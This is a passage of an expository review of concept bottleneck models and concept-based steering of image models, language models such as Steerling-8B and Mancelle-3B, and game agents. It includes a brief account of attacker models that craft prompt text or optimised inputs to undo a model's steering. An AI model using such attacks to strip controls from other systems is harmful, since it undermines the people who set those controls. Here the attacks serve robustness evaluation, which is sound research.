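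The amount of leakage varies widely between datasets. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) left some properties of each image off the concept list and measured how much the concept layer still revealed about them. In one set of synthetic images, the concept layer of a standard bottleneck model removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted properties that affected the label, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network. For birds the figure was 3.8% for both, so the bottleneck model leaked as much as the ordinary network. For photographs of animals the figure was about 1.4%.

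### Remove the leakage or live with it?

Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in a standard bottleneck can raise the model's error, and they blame the training objective. The concept loss trains each value to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. To remove that extra information, they add a third loss that pulls each value toward a fixed target, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". For a concept that blackbirds and choughs share, this loss would pull both birds' values toward +3 and penalize any difference between them.

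At its strongest setting, the new loss eliminated the measured leakage in both sets of synthetic images and reduced it from 3.8% to 2.4% for birds. It also lowered accuracy on birds from 77.6% to 73.5%. On one synthetic task, where the concepts provide little information about the label, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues don't see this drop as a problem, because they say the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts, but it may be a problem for someone who needs the right answer.

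Weaker settings look more useful. The weakest left accuracy on birds at 78.3%, and the weak and medium settings responded best to corrections as long as some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal photographs, where there was already little leakage, every method responded about equally well.

A different penalty seems to avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalized the total information that the concept layer holds about the image. On birds, the accuracy of a jointly trained model rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. With the penalty, accuracy also rose steadily over a series of corrections, instead of dipping noticeably partway through. Their leakage measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, fell from 4.69 to 2.01, but Parisini and colleagues found that score unreliable, so the steadier response to corrections is better evidence.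 Accuracy may have survived because the training objective also rewards concepts for predicting the label, which can partly offset the penalty on leakage that helps with the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing leakage is the wrong goal. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a strict model can use only what is on the list. With 22 bird attributes instead of 112, a strict, independently trained model identified the right species 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with the same attributes and 500 extra unconstrained numbers reached 73.3%. Those extra numbers bypass the named attributes, and Koh and colleagues had warned that such a bypass might carry the concept a person is trying to correct.

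The hybrid could still be corrected, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 attributes corrected. It also used the attributes in much the same way as the strict model. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the strict model's top five, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting point.

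Whether an override fixed the answer depended on how the model was trained. Some leaky models, including a large hybrid without special training, hardly responded to corrections when the list of concepts was short. Espinosa Zarlenga gives two conditions for success. The first is that an override must not erase the leaked information. The hybrid stores this information in separate numbers that an override doesn't change. *Concept embedding models* keep it by computing two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". An override switches from one to the other, and both can carry information about the rest of the image.

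The second condition is that training must include corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the label error when every listed concept is set to its true value. The label predictor then learns to combine corrected concepts with the other information the model has extracted from the photograph. Adding this loss made previously unresponsive models respond to corrections, and in one unoptimized test it lengthened training by about 10%.

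The method even worked on a network with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons and overwrote them with the true attributes during part of the training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to track their attributes fairly well without direct training, with an average score of 81% (chance is 50%). The designer still assigned the neurons, so this counts as built-in structure, but the result suggests that practice with corrections may matter more than accurate concept predictions.

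Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can badly weaken corrections when conditions change and sets aside the risk that a model will learn shortcuts. So the case for tolerating leakage is strongest when new photographs resemble the training data.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

A model may have hundreds of concepts, and few people will check them all. Training a model with every concept corrected doesn't prepare it for someone who corrects only three. Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*.

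Verghese and colleagues proved that two previously proposed conditions for harmless leakage don't guarantee harmless corrections. The first condition is that the leaked part holds everything relevant that the concepts miss, and the second is that each concept's own information stays in its own value. They constructed cases that meet the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the first, yet in which correcting a concept to its true value does arbitrarily large damage.

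The blackbird in glare shows how this can happen. Suppose glare always lowers the wing value, and the model has learned to compensate by using the extra numbers to push the answer toward "black bird". If a person corrects the wing value, that push remains and the total is too high. The model has never received that combination of values before.

To see how often corrections do harm, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes. They corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders and tracked the average loss. Without special training, correcting all 50 attributes raised the loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term, correcting them all lowered it by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its uncorrected level at some point.

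The paper's own remedy is to train the model on partial corrections too. Training corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalizes the model if that last correction raises the loss. The penalty adjusts only the label predictor and the extra numbers, so training can't lower it by changing the concept predictions. Together with the earlier loss, the penalty reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

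Half the orders is still a lot, but most of the harm was slight. An order counted as harmful if the average loss rose at all, and the worst rise along the way averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Averages over many photographs can hide a few predictions that a correction made much worse. The harm also grew as the concept lists left out more of what mattered for the label.

### Carrying a correction over to new inputs

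Even a perfect override fixes only one photograph. If the next blackbird is also in glare, the birdwatcher has to correct the wings again.

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) store each override with the network's internal description of the image. When a new image arrives, the program finds the nearest stored mistake and applies the same override if the match is close enough. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. If the cutoff is too strict, no corrections transfer to new images, and if it is too loose, the program overrides concepts in images the model had already handled correctly. Steinmann and colleagues look for the loosest cutoff that doesn't lower overall accuracy.

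They compared this with leaving the model alone and with fine-tuning its weights on the data behind the corrections. One test reused corrections made on bird photographs on copies of the same photographs with blur, noise or changed colors. In the other two, the model labeled handwritten digits as odd or even, with the digit itself as the concept. Training had included very few 9s in one of these, and the digits' colors were misleading in the other. The figures are the percentage of labels that were correct.

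| Test | No reuse | Stored overrides | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, few 9s in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Digits, misleading colors | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

On the images where the program did reuse an override, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% for birds and from 20.1% to 85.9% for digits with misleading colors. The overall gains are smaller because most mistakes weren't close enough to a stored one. The bird test is also an easy form of transfer, since the birds were the same. In a harder test, a model that had learned from handwritten digits had to read house numbers. Stored overrides raised its accuracy from 51.0%, about chance, to 57.3%.

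Fine-tuning transferred better in two of the three tests, by a wide margin when colors were misleading. But stored overrides need no further training, and a person can delete any that turn out to be mistaken. The memory can also flag likely mistakes for a person to check. With misleading colors, it separated right from wrong answers much better than the model's own confidence did (83.4% against 65.7%, where 50% is chance), though the two were nearly equal on ordinary bird photographs.

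Overriding concepts can't fix some mistakes. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a model can get every concept right and still give the wrong label, either because the list of concepts is missing something or because the label predictor relies on a false association. Fixing this requires changing the list or the weights from concepts to labels. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the label predictor is a single linear layer with one weight for each pairing of an attribute and a species. Setting one of these weights to zero stops that attribute from directly affecting that species' score in every photograph, as the engineer did with mud in the potato machine. This carries the same risk if the attribute's value leaks.

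A designer can also rule out bad connections before training. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) start from a diagram of which concepts may affect which labels and remove every connection not shown in it. In their clothing example, "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops", and "tops" depends on "clothes". A person can override "clothes" and have the model update "tops" as well, so one correction reaches several concepts, but only for that image.

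Changing the label predictor does not fix a faulty concept detector. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the parts of a hummingbird that showed certain attributes. The scores for several of those attributes went up instead of down, and the predictions for two of the four attributes displayed in the paper became wrong, but the model still named the right species. A detector like this may be responding to something other than the feature it is named after, and it can fail in new surroundings no matter how often someone overrides its output.

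Named concepts can still make a model less dependent on image backgrounds. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network was wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models were wrong between 48% and 50% of the time. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training, and any one background was less useful for detecting it.

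## Do named concepts give reliable control over a language model?

The bird and knee models choose from a fixed set of labels, so a short list of concepts covers most of what they need, but a language model can write about almost anything. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) added concept layers to language models for both classifying and generating text. The company Guide Labs took the idea much further with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts.

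### How Steerling-8B works

Nobody could label a training set with that many concepts by hand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how Guide Labs derived the concepts from tags on millions of documents, had a language model name them, and trained a smaller model to mark which ones appear in each of 11 billion passages. The names are reasonably good. Nine people rated the words most typical of 100 concepts, and they found a recognizable idea in 55% of their ratings and an incoherent one in 17%.

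Steerling first processes text through ordinary transformer layers, which produce an internal state *h*. A concept module then splits *h* into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

The first sum covers the named concepts. Each has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about 101,000 discovered concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual ε is the rest of *h*.

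The output layer is linear, so the score of a possible next word *y* splits the same way. If W_y is the output layer's vector for that word, then

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Suppose the model is completing a complaint about a landlord, and the word "deposit" has a score of 3.0. The concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" has an activation of 0.6, and the product of its vector and the vector for "deposit" is 3, so it contributes 1.8 to the score. Other concepts contribute 0.9 and the residual 0.3. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the score to 1.2, which makes "deposit" about six times less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. This works only if the software keeps the residual fixed, because recomputing it as whatever remains of *h* would add the 1.8 back.

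Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_language + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_reconstruction + λ₃L_independence.

The language loss measures how well the model fills in masked words. (Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in blocks of text rather than writing strictly one word at a time.)

The concept loss compares the activations of the named concepts with the labels. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the loss combines a concept's activations into the probability that it appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is the concept's activation at token *t*. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

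The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what is left of *h* after subtracting the correctly labeled ones. The independence loss penalizes correlation between the named and discovered parts, so that they don't carry the same information. Guide Labs also used the labels in place of the predicted activations during much of training, to limit leakage.

In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs attributes over 84% of the model's output to the concept module and argues that editing concepts therefore changes what the model does. But that figure combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person can control by name.

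### Amplifying and suppressing a concept

Guide Labs amplifies a concept with the usual steering method rather than by raising its activation in the formula above. It scales the concept's vector to unit length to get a direction *e*, then adds γe to the internal state at every masked position from a chosen layer onward. The strength γ is a fixed target divided by the largest value of e·W_y over all words, so the same target has a similar maximum effect for every concept. Because later layers process the altered state, the exact formula for the last layer can't predict the result.

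Suppression uses a negative γ and also lowers the scores of words associated with the concept:

score(y) ← score(y) − s × max(0, e·W_y).

The maximum prevents subtraction from raising the scores of words that point away from the concept. When Guide Labs suppressed a publishing concept without the maximum, unrelated words such as "problem" became more likely.

All the published tests of these operations come from the developer. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested steering the model toward 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, with a language model grading the results. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the average for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

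Guide Labs later published a test with less favorable results. It used an earlier checkpoint, from before the company trained the model to respond to steering. The test covered 72 concepts and scored outputs from 0 to 2 on both concept and quality. It combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
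| Before steering training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before steering training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before steering training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After steering training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Describing the concept in the prompt worked better overall than steering the same checkpoint. Steering did worst on rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered an injected concept during training.

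It therefore added short training phases in which a program injected a concept at the words that expressed it. One extra loss rewarded the model for activating that concept, and another for choosing words typical of it. In a comparison that isolated these phases, they raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. Most of the rise in the concept score seems to have come from the other training done at the same time.

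The developer's safety result is closer to a correction. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the unmodified model responded harmfully to harmful prompts 80% of the time, and concept control reduced this to 29%. One version of the control suppressed the concepts behind a harmful answer, and another copied the activations of "I cannot help with that" over those of the harmful prompt. Guide Labs reports that concept control beat fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples, but Llama is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The company gives no sample size. It also gives no results for harmless prompts, which matter because copying a refusal onto every prompt would stop useful answers as well as harmful ones.

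### The medical triage test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the only independent test, in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave language models 400 medical messages and asked whether each one described a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. A doctor wrote 200 of the messages, and 132 of those described hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients' records, and 12 of those described hazards. The models answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards, while the dense model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65.

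Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

- **Concept steering (Steerling).** For each message, they found the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, and overwrote them with a fixed value at every token.
- **Sparse autoencoder steering (Qwen).** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a large set of features, few of which should be active at once. They trained one on Qwen's middle layer, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at their average level in detected hazards.
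- **Activation patching (Qwen).** They tracked how highly each layer ranked words such as "emergency" and chose layer 22, where detected and missed hazards differed most. There they pushed the internal state from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones.
- **A steering vector (Qwen).** They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize hazards from each layer's internal state. The best probe was at layer 23, where they applied the same kind of push.

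The table gives the main results. The concept results cover only the messages that the doctor wrote, while Qwen's cover all 400.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set near the top of their normal range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
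| Qwen, sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Concept steering did not fix more than it broke at any setting, and choosing relevant concepts was no better than choosing random ones (p = 0.84). By these results, the model with named concepts was harder to correct than the dense one.

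### Was it a fair comparison?

Steerling could barely tell hazards from harmless messages, which limits how much a correction can help. Across all 400 messages, it raised an alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages, which is close to guessing.

The result also looks a lot like what chance would produce. Steerling had detected 36% of the doctor's 132 hazards. If it had answered all of them again, with a 36% chance of flagging each one, it would have fixed about 30 misses and lost about 30 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts fixed 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections. The original answers were randomly sampled, and Basu and colleagues report no repeat run without steering, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

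The two models were also trained differently. Nguyen states that Steerling-8B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The Qwen model was instruction-tuned. Asking both to act as a triage assistant therefore favors Qwen, whatever their internal structure.

The override also differed from how Guide Labs amplifies concepts. Basu and colleagues replaced activations in the concept module, after all the transformer layers had run, while Guide Labs adds a direction in the earlier layers. But setting a concept to zero resembles the suppression method that Nguyen had described a month earlier, and Guide Labs had promised in the release announcement that such edits would work. Basu and colleagues were reasonable to test that promise, but they didn't test the steering method in Guide Labs' June report.

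Basu and colleagues singled out switching hazard concepts off as the best setting for detecting hazards, which is strange, though setting them near the top of their normal range gave a slightly better net gain. One possible reason switching them off helped is that the researchers chose the 20 concepts by how much their activity differed between detected and missed hazards, in either direction. Some may have been more active in the missed hazards, and switching those off could help.

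But the concepts were barely active to begin with, with an average activation of 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones. In the landlord example, going from 0.05 to 0 would lower the score of "deposit" by only 0.15. Setting a concept to 1 took it well above 0.628, the highest activation of any concept in the 400 messages. Since one setting changed the activations very little and the other pushed them far outside the range seen in the messages, noise is the most likely explanation for which setting did better.

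Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparsity, since 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. But the remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is still about 27 per message, and Guide Labs designed the finished model to use at most 32 named concepts for any one word, so the sparsity is less serious than it sounds. A bigger problem is that the chosen concepts differed by only 0.002 between detected and missed hazards, and the override was supposed to correct this difference.

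Basu and colleagues also mistakenly describe the library as medical. Guide Labs built it from general web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and it has more concepts in science, technology and the social sciences than in medicine. Basu and colleagues also credit Sun and colleagues with "over 33,000 supervised medical concepts", so they may have confused the two projects. A library built for medicine might have included concepts that separate urgent messages from routine ones.

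Qwen's net gain of 15 probably overstates the improvement, because it doesn't count false alarms. A model that told every patient to call an ambulance would catch all 79 missed hazards and lose none of the 65 correct detections. Basu and colleagues don't report how steering affected the 256 harmless messages. They also tested the steering vector on the same 144 hazards they used to build it.

Some of the 19 fixes may only be changes in wording. The program that scored the answers recognized "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a looser program, Qwen missed 39 hazards instead of 79. Basu and colleagues point out that the same program scored steered and unsteered answers. But the vector is the difference between answers the program counted and answers it didn't, so it may partly push Qwen toward phrases the program recognizes.

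The direction of the vector seems to matter. Pushing along it at strength 5 produced a net gain of 10, while a push of the same strength in a random direction produced a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

The sparse autoencoder result is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. However, they trained 16,384 features on only 62,662 tokens, or about four tokens per feature, and roughly 1,455 were active at once, which isn't very sparse. No detections changed, even with random features at the same layer. A software fault that prevented the change from taking effect would produce the same result.

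The paper's larger claim is that Qwen "knows" about the hazards it fails to report. The best probe ranked a random hazard above a random harmless message 98.2% of the time. But the doctor wrote most of the hazards, while most of the harmless messages came from real records, so a probe that recognized only who wrote a message would get the order right about 83% of the time. Qwen's internal state may well contain the right answer, but this test overstates how clearly it does.

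The triage test is good evidence that nobody should rely on this override to fix Steerling's medical mistakes. It can't show whether named concepts make a model easier or harder to correct. Testing that would require comparing two versions of the same instruction-tuned model, one with a concept module and one without, and counting false alarms.

### What happens before the concept layer

A more basic reason to doubt that Steerling's concepts give control over its mistakes is that the concept module comes after the last transformer layer. By the time a concept has an activation, the model has done nearly all the computation for predicting the next word. The formula shows exactly how much "risk and danger" contributed to the word "ambulance", but not why the earlier layers activated that concept or failed to activate it.

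The exactness isn't evidence that the concepts are the right ones, either. For any vector *a* at all,

h·W = a·W + (h − a)·W.

A module of random vectors would give an equally exact breakdown, because the residual would make up the difference. Any meaning in the breakdown has to come from the training losses and from tests of what changing a concept does.

In the knee model, the concepts come before the conclusion, so correcting a finding makes the model recompute the grade. In Steerling, the concepts come after most of the computation, just before the model produces a word. Suppose it wrongly classifies a message about chest pain as routine, and the concept "reassurance" becomes active. Suppressing that concept may remove the reassuring words, but the earlier layers will still have classified the message as routine. The new wording can influence later words, since the model takes its own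 text as input, but nothing makes it correct the classification.

Guide Labs limits its guarantee to particular questions about an output and says it is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". Control at the last layer is enough for some purposes. If a model mentions a subject it should avoid, lowering the scores of the relevant words addresses the fault directly, though the model may still refer to the subject in other words.

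### Training for control from the start

Another design puts the controls at the input. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained Mancelle-3B, a language model with a separate channel for describing the text it is about to write. Their argument starts from how an ordinary model deals with context. Suppose its training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and *f* is the source. The model's prediction is then a mixture:

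p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, f) × p(f | text).

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, which depends on the text so far. Anyone can shift this estimate by adding a few sentences in the style of Reddit. If the model instead receives *f* through a separate channel, the formula no longer includes this estimate.

Mancelle uses 844 descriptive units instead of one source label. Castillo and colleagues made the units by grouping 7,208 sparse autoencoder features from another language model, Gemma 3. For each training passage of roughly 256 tokens, a program specified some units that were active in the passage and some that were not, and Mancelle then had to predict the passage. Mancelle learns to use the units because they describe text it hasn't yet seen. The researchers also cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and joined them to the continuations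 of other documents, which made the preceding text a less reliable guide to what came next.

When the trained model writes, it predicts the units for its next passage, and a person can replace them. Every layer that generates text can read but not change these units. The replacements therefore act throughout the computation, whereas Steerling's concept module acts only at the end.

Castillo and colleagues compared this with steering added to dense models after training. They steered each model toward a concept, then had another language model search for text to add to the user's request that would make the steered model drop the concept. The table shows the average concept score, from 0 to 2, over 50 concepts.

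| Model and method | Before attack | After attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units replaced | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| Pythia 2.8B, steering vector | 0.50 | 0.36 | 71% |
| Pythia 2.8B, small set of extra weights per concept | 0.84 | 0.59 | 70% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a concept in the prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, concept in the prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |

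Mancelle clearly beats steering vectors, and its control is much harder to undo than that of an ordinary prompt. The most informative comparison, though, is with the dense model in the fourth row, which Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of steered conversations as Mancelle. That model expressed the concept more strongly than Mancelle both before and after the attack. They note that the comparison favors the dense model, because its instructions took the same form in training and in the test.

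Control of the dense model was weaker under stronger attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke the steering on 21 of the dense model's 47 concepts, compared with 2 of 37 for Mancelle. When the attacker optimized the input numerically instead of writing words, the dense model's score fell to 0.56, while Mancelle's stayed at 1.06. Attacks that wrote directly into Mancelle's internal layers did remove most of its steering.

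A smaller experiment used the same data and training recipe for Mancelle-400M and a dense model of about the same size. Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51. The dense model reached 0.93 with extra weights for each concept and 1.43 with a steering vector, but the steering vector made its text no longer fluent. The experiment didn't include a dense model fine-tuned to follow concepts in the prompt, which was the strongest competitor at the larger size. So building in a control channel seems to make steering more robust, but fine-tuning may be enough to make it strong.

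Correcting a model often means removing something, and the result depends on how a person gives the instruction. Reversing the signal for a concept steered Mancelle away from it, with less damage to fluency than in the dense models. Describing in words what to avoid made the concept more prominent, because the program that translates descriptions into units detected the subject but not the negation.

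None of these tests required Mancelle to correct an error. They measured whether a theme appeared, whether the text was fluent and whether it addressed the request, but not whether it was true. When Mancelle-3B was asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and steered toward loans and mortgages, it wrote that the beef's cost is "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". It also wrote that the beef typically comes from Argentina, when it comes from Japan. With weaker steering, the model stopped mentioning loans but still placed the cattle in South America.

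## Do corrections to objects and relations carry over to new situations?

A concept such as "black wings" describes a whole photograph, so if the photograph shows two birds, the concept doesn't specify which one has black wings. This is an example of the binding problem that Greff and colleagues describe. Slots are meant to avoid it by giving each object its own part of the model's representation, which a person could correct separately. Some models also compute relations between named objects, such as the distance between a player and a ball.

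Researchers have mostly used these models to study shortcuts, where a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer during training. There is good evidence that built-in structure helps people notice shortcuts, mixed evidence that it makes them easier to remove, and weak evidence that it prevents models from learning them.

### How slots divide up an image

In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, an image network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each describing a small region and its position. The slots start as random vectors drawn from one shared distribution. For each region *i* and slot *j*, the model computes a match score

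Mᵢⱼ = kᵢ · qⱼ / √D,

where kᵢ comes from the region, qⱼ comes from the slot and D is the length of both vectors. A softmax over the slots then turns the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).

The sum runs over all slots *l*, so the shares of each region add up to 1, and one slot can gain a larger share only if another loses some. This is the sense in which slots compete. Each slot then takes an average of the regions' contents vᵢ, weighted by its shares:

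uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ.

A small network, shared by all slots, combines this average with the slot's previous value. The model repeats the whole procedure, normally three times.

Suppose a picture has three regions, two showing a ball and one showing a cube, and there are two slots.

| Region | Score for slot A | Score for slot B | Share of slot A | Share of slot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, left half | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
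| Ball, right half | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Cube | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Slot A's shares add up to 1.88, of which 1.61 comes from the ball, so its average is 86% ball. Slot B's average is 65% cube. In the next round, slot A should match the ball better and slot B should match the cube better, which makes the division sharper.

One version of the model learns to find objects without being told where they are. It learns by redrawing the picture, with each slot producing a partial image and a mask that marks where that image belongs. On rendered scenes with up to six simple objects, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Another version uses labels supplied by people to learn to predict each object's shape, size, color, material and position from its slot.

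### What a slot does not guarantee

All slots start from the same distribution and use the same weights, so an object in slot 2 on one run may be in slot 5 on the next. This matters in games and video, where a model has to follow an object over time. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) reorders the slots during training to match the model's predictions. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) starts each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, which makes an object less likely to switch slots.

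A slot also doesn't always hold exactly one object. The designer usually fixes the number of slots in advance, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaSlot* that this can split one object across several slots. In one of their examples, an earlier method divides a train into unrelated parts. The original method also occasionally cut a picture into stripes.

The numbers inside a slot have no assigned meanings either, so without labels, nobody knows which of them carry color. A person can apply a useful correction such as "ignore color in every slot" only after training has connected the slots to named attributes. Correcting the model with "ignore slot 3" is useless because slot 3 may hold something else next time.

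### Correcting attributes instead of image regions

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tested corrections of this kind on CLEVR-Hans, a set of rendered scenes with deliberately misleading training images. In the three-class version, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is gray in every training image of that class but randomly colored in the test images, so a model that has learned to rely on gray will make mistakes. The second class has a similar misleading pattern, a small sphere that is always metal during training. The third class has none.

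Pointing at part of a picture can't correct a mistake like this, because the cube's color and shape occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network trained on handwritten digits, where each digit from 0 to 9 had its own color. It got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images, where the colors no longer matched the digits. A heat map of what had influenced one wrong answer highlighted the digit, which was the correct part of the image.

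One study compared a dense image classifier with a two-stage model. The first stage uses slot attention to turn the scene into a table, with a row for each object and columns for its attributes. The second stage classifies the scene from the table. Both models received feedback through an extra training loss term that penalized differences between what the model relied on and what it should have relied on. The feedback marked the relevant objects in each training image for the dense model, and the relevant table entries for the two-stage model. A program supplied all the feedback in place of a person.

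The table gives the accuracies in percent. The validation images contain the same misleading attributes as the training images, and the test images don't.

| Classes | Model and type of feedback | Validation, no feedback | Test, no feedback | Test, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dense, image regions | 99.6 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| 3 | Slots, object attributes | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| 7 | Dense, image regions | 96.1 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
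| 7 | Slots, object attributes | 96.9 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

With three classes, feedback on attributes removed about half of the slot model's test errors, while feedback on regions barely helped the dense model. The difference was much smaller with seven classes, where feedback removed 44% of the slot model's errors and 31% of the dense model's, so pointing the dense model to the right objects can sometimes help.

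Stammer and colleagues pretrained the slot model's first stage on scenes with labeled attributes but gave the dense classifier no such training. This may explain part of the slot model's lead before any correction. Even with this pretraining, the slot model's accuracy dropped by 17 points from validation to test in the three-class version, so a table of correctly named attributes did not prevent it from learning the shortcut.

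The feedback also applied the true rule for each class to all the training images, and someone correcting a real model would rarely have feedback that complete. A more realistic test used one general rule, that gray should never affect the answer. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53% to about 83%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to about 83%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Results varied a lot between training runs, and Stammer and colleagues don't explain the loss. The model, no longer able to use gray, may have relied more on the misleading metal sphere. A correction can therefore have poor specificity even when its rule is correct and easy to state.

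### A shortcut in Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent the more reliable guide.

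Delfosse and colleagues discovered this shortcut with SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which choose their moves in stages. The first stage is a list of named objects with their positions and other properties. The second computes relations from the list, such as distances and speeds. A small network then learns by trial and error which move to make, and a program converts it into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. The researchers used a program to read the object list from the game's memory, so the agent did not have to find the objects itself.

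The decision tree for Pong chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Heat maps of dense agents had not revealed a problem because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both dense agents and SCoBots fell to the level of random play.

This is good evidence that structure can expose a shortcut, even in models without that structure, because anyone who had read the tree knew what to test in the dense agents. It is equally clear evidence that structure doesn't prevent shortcuts, since the SCoBots had learned the same one from a list in which every object had the right name and position.

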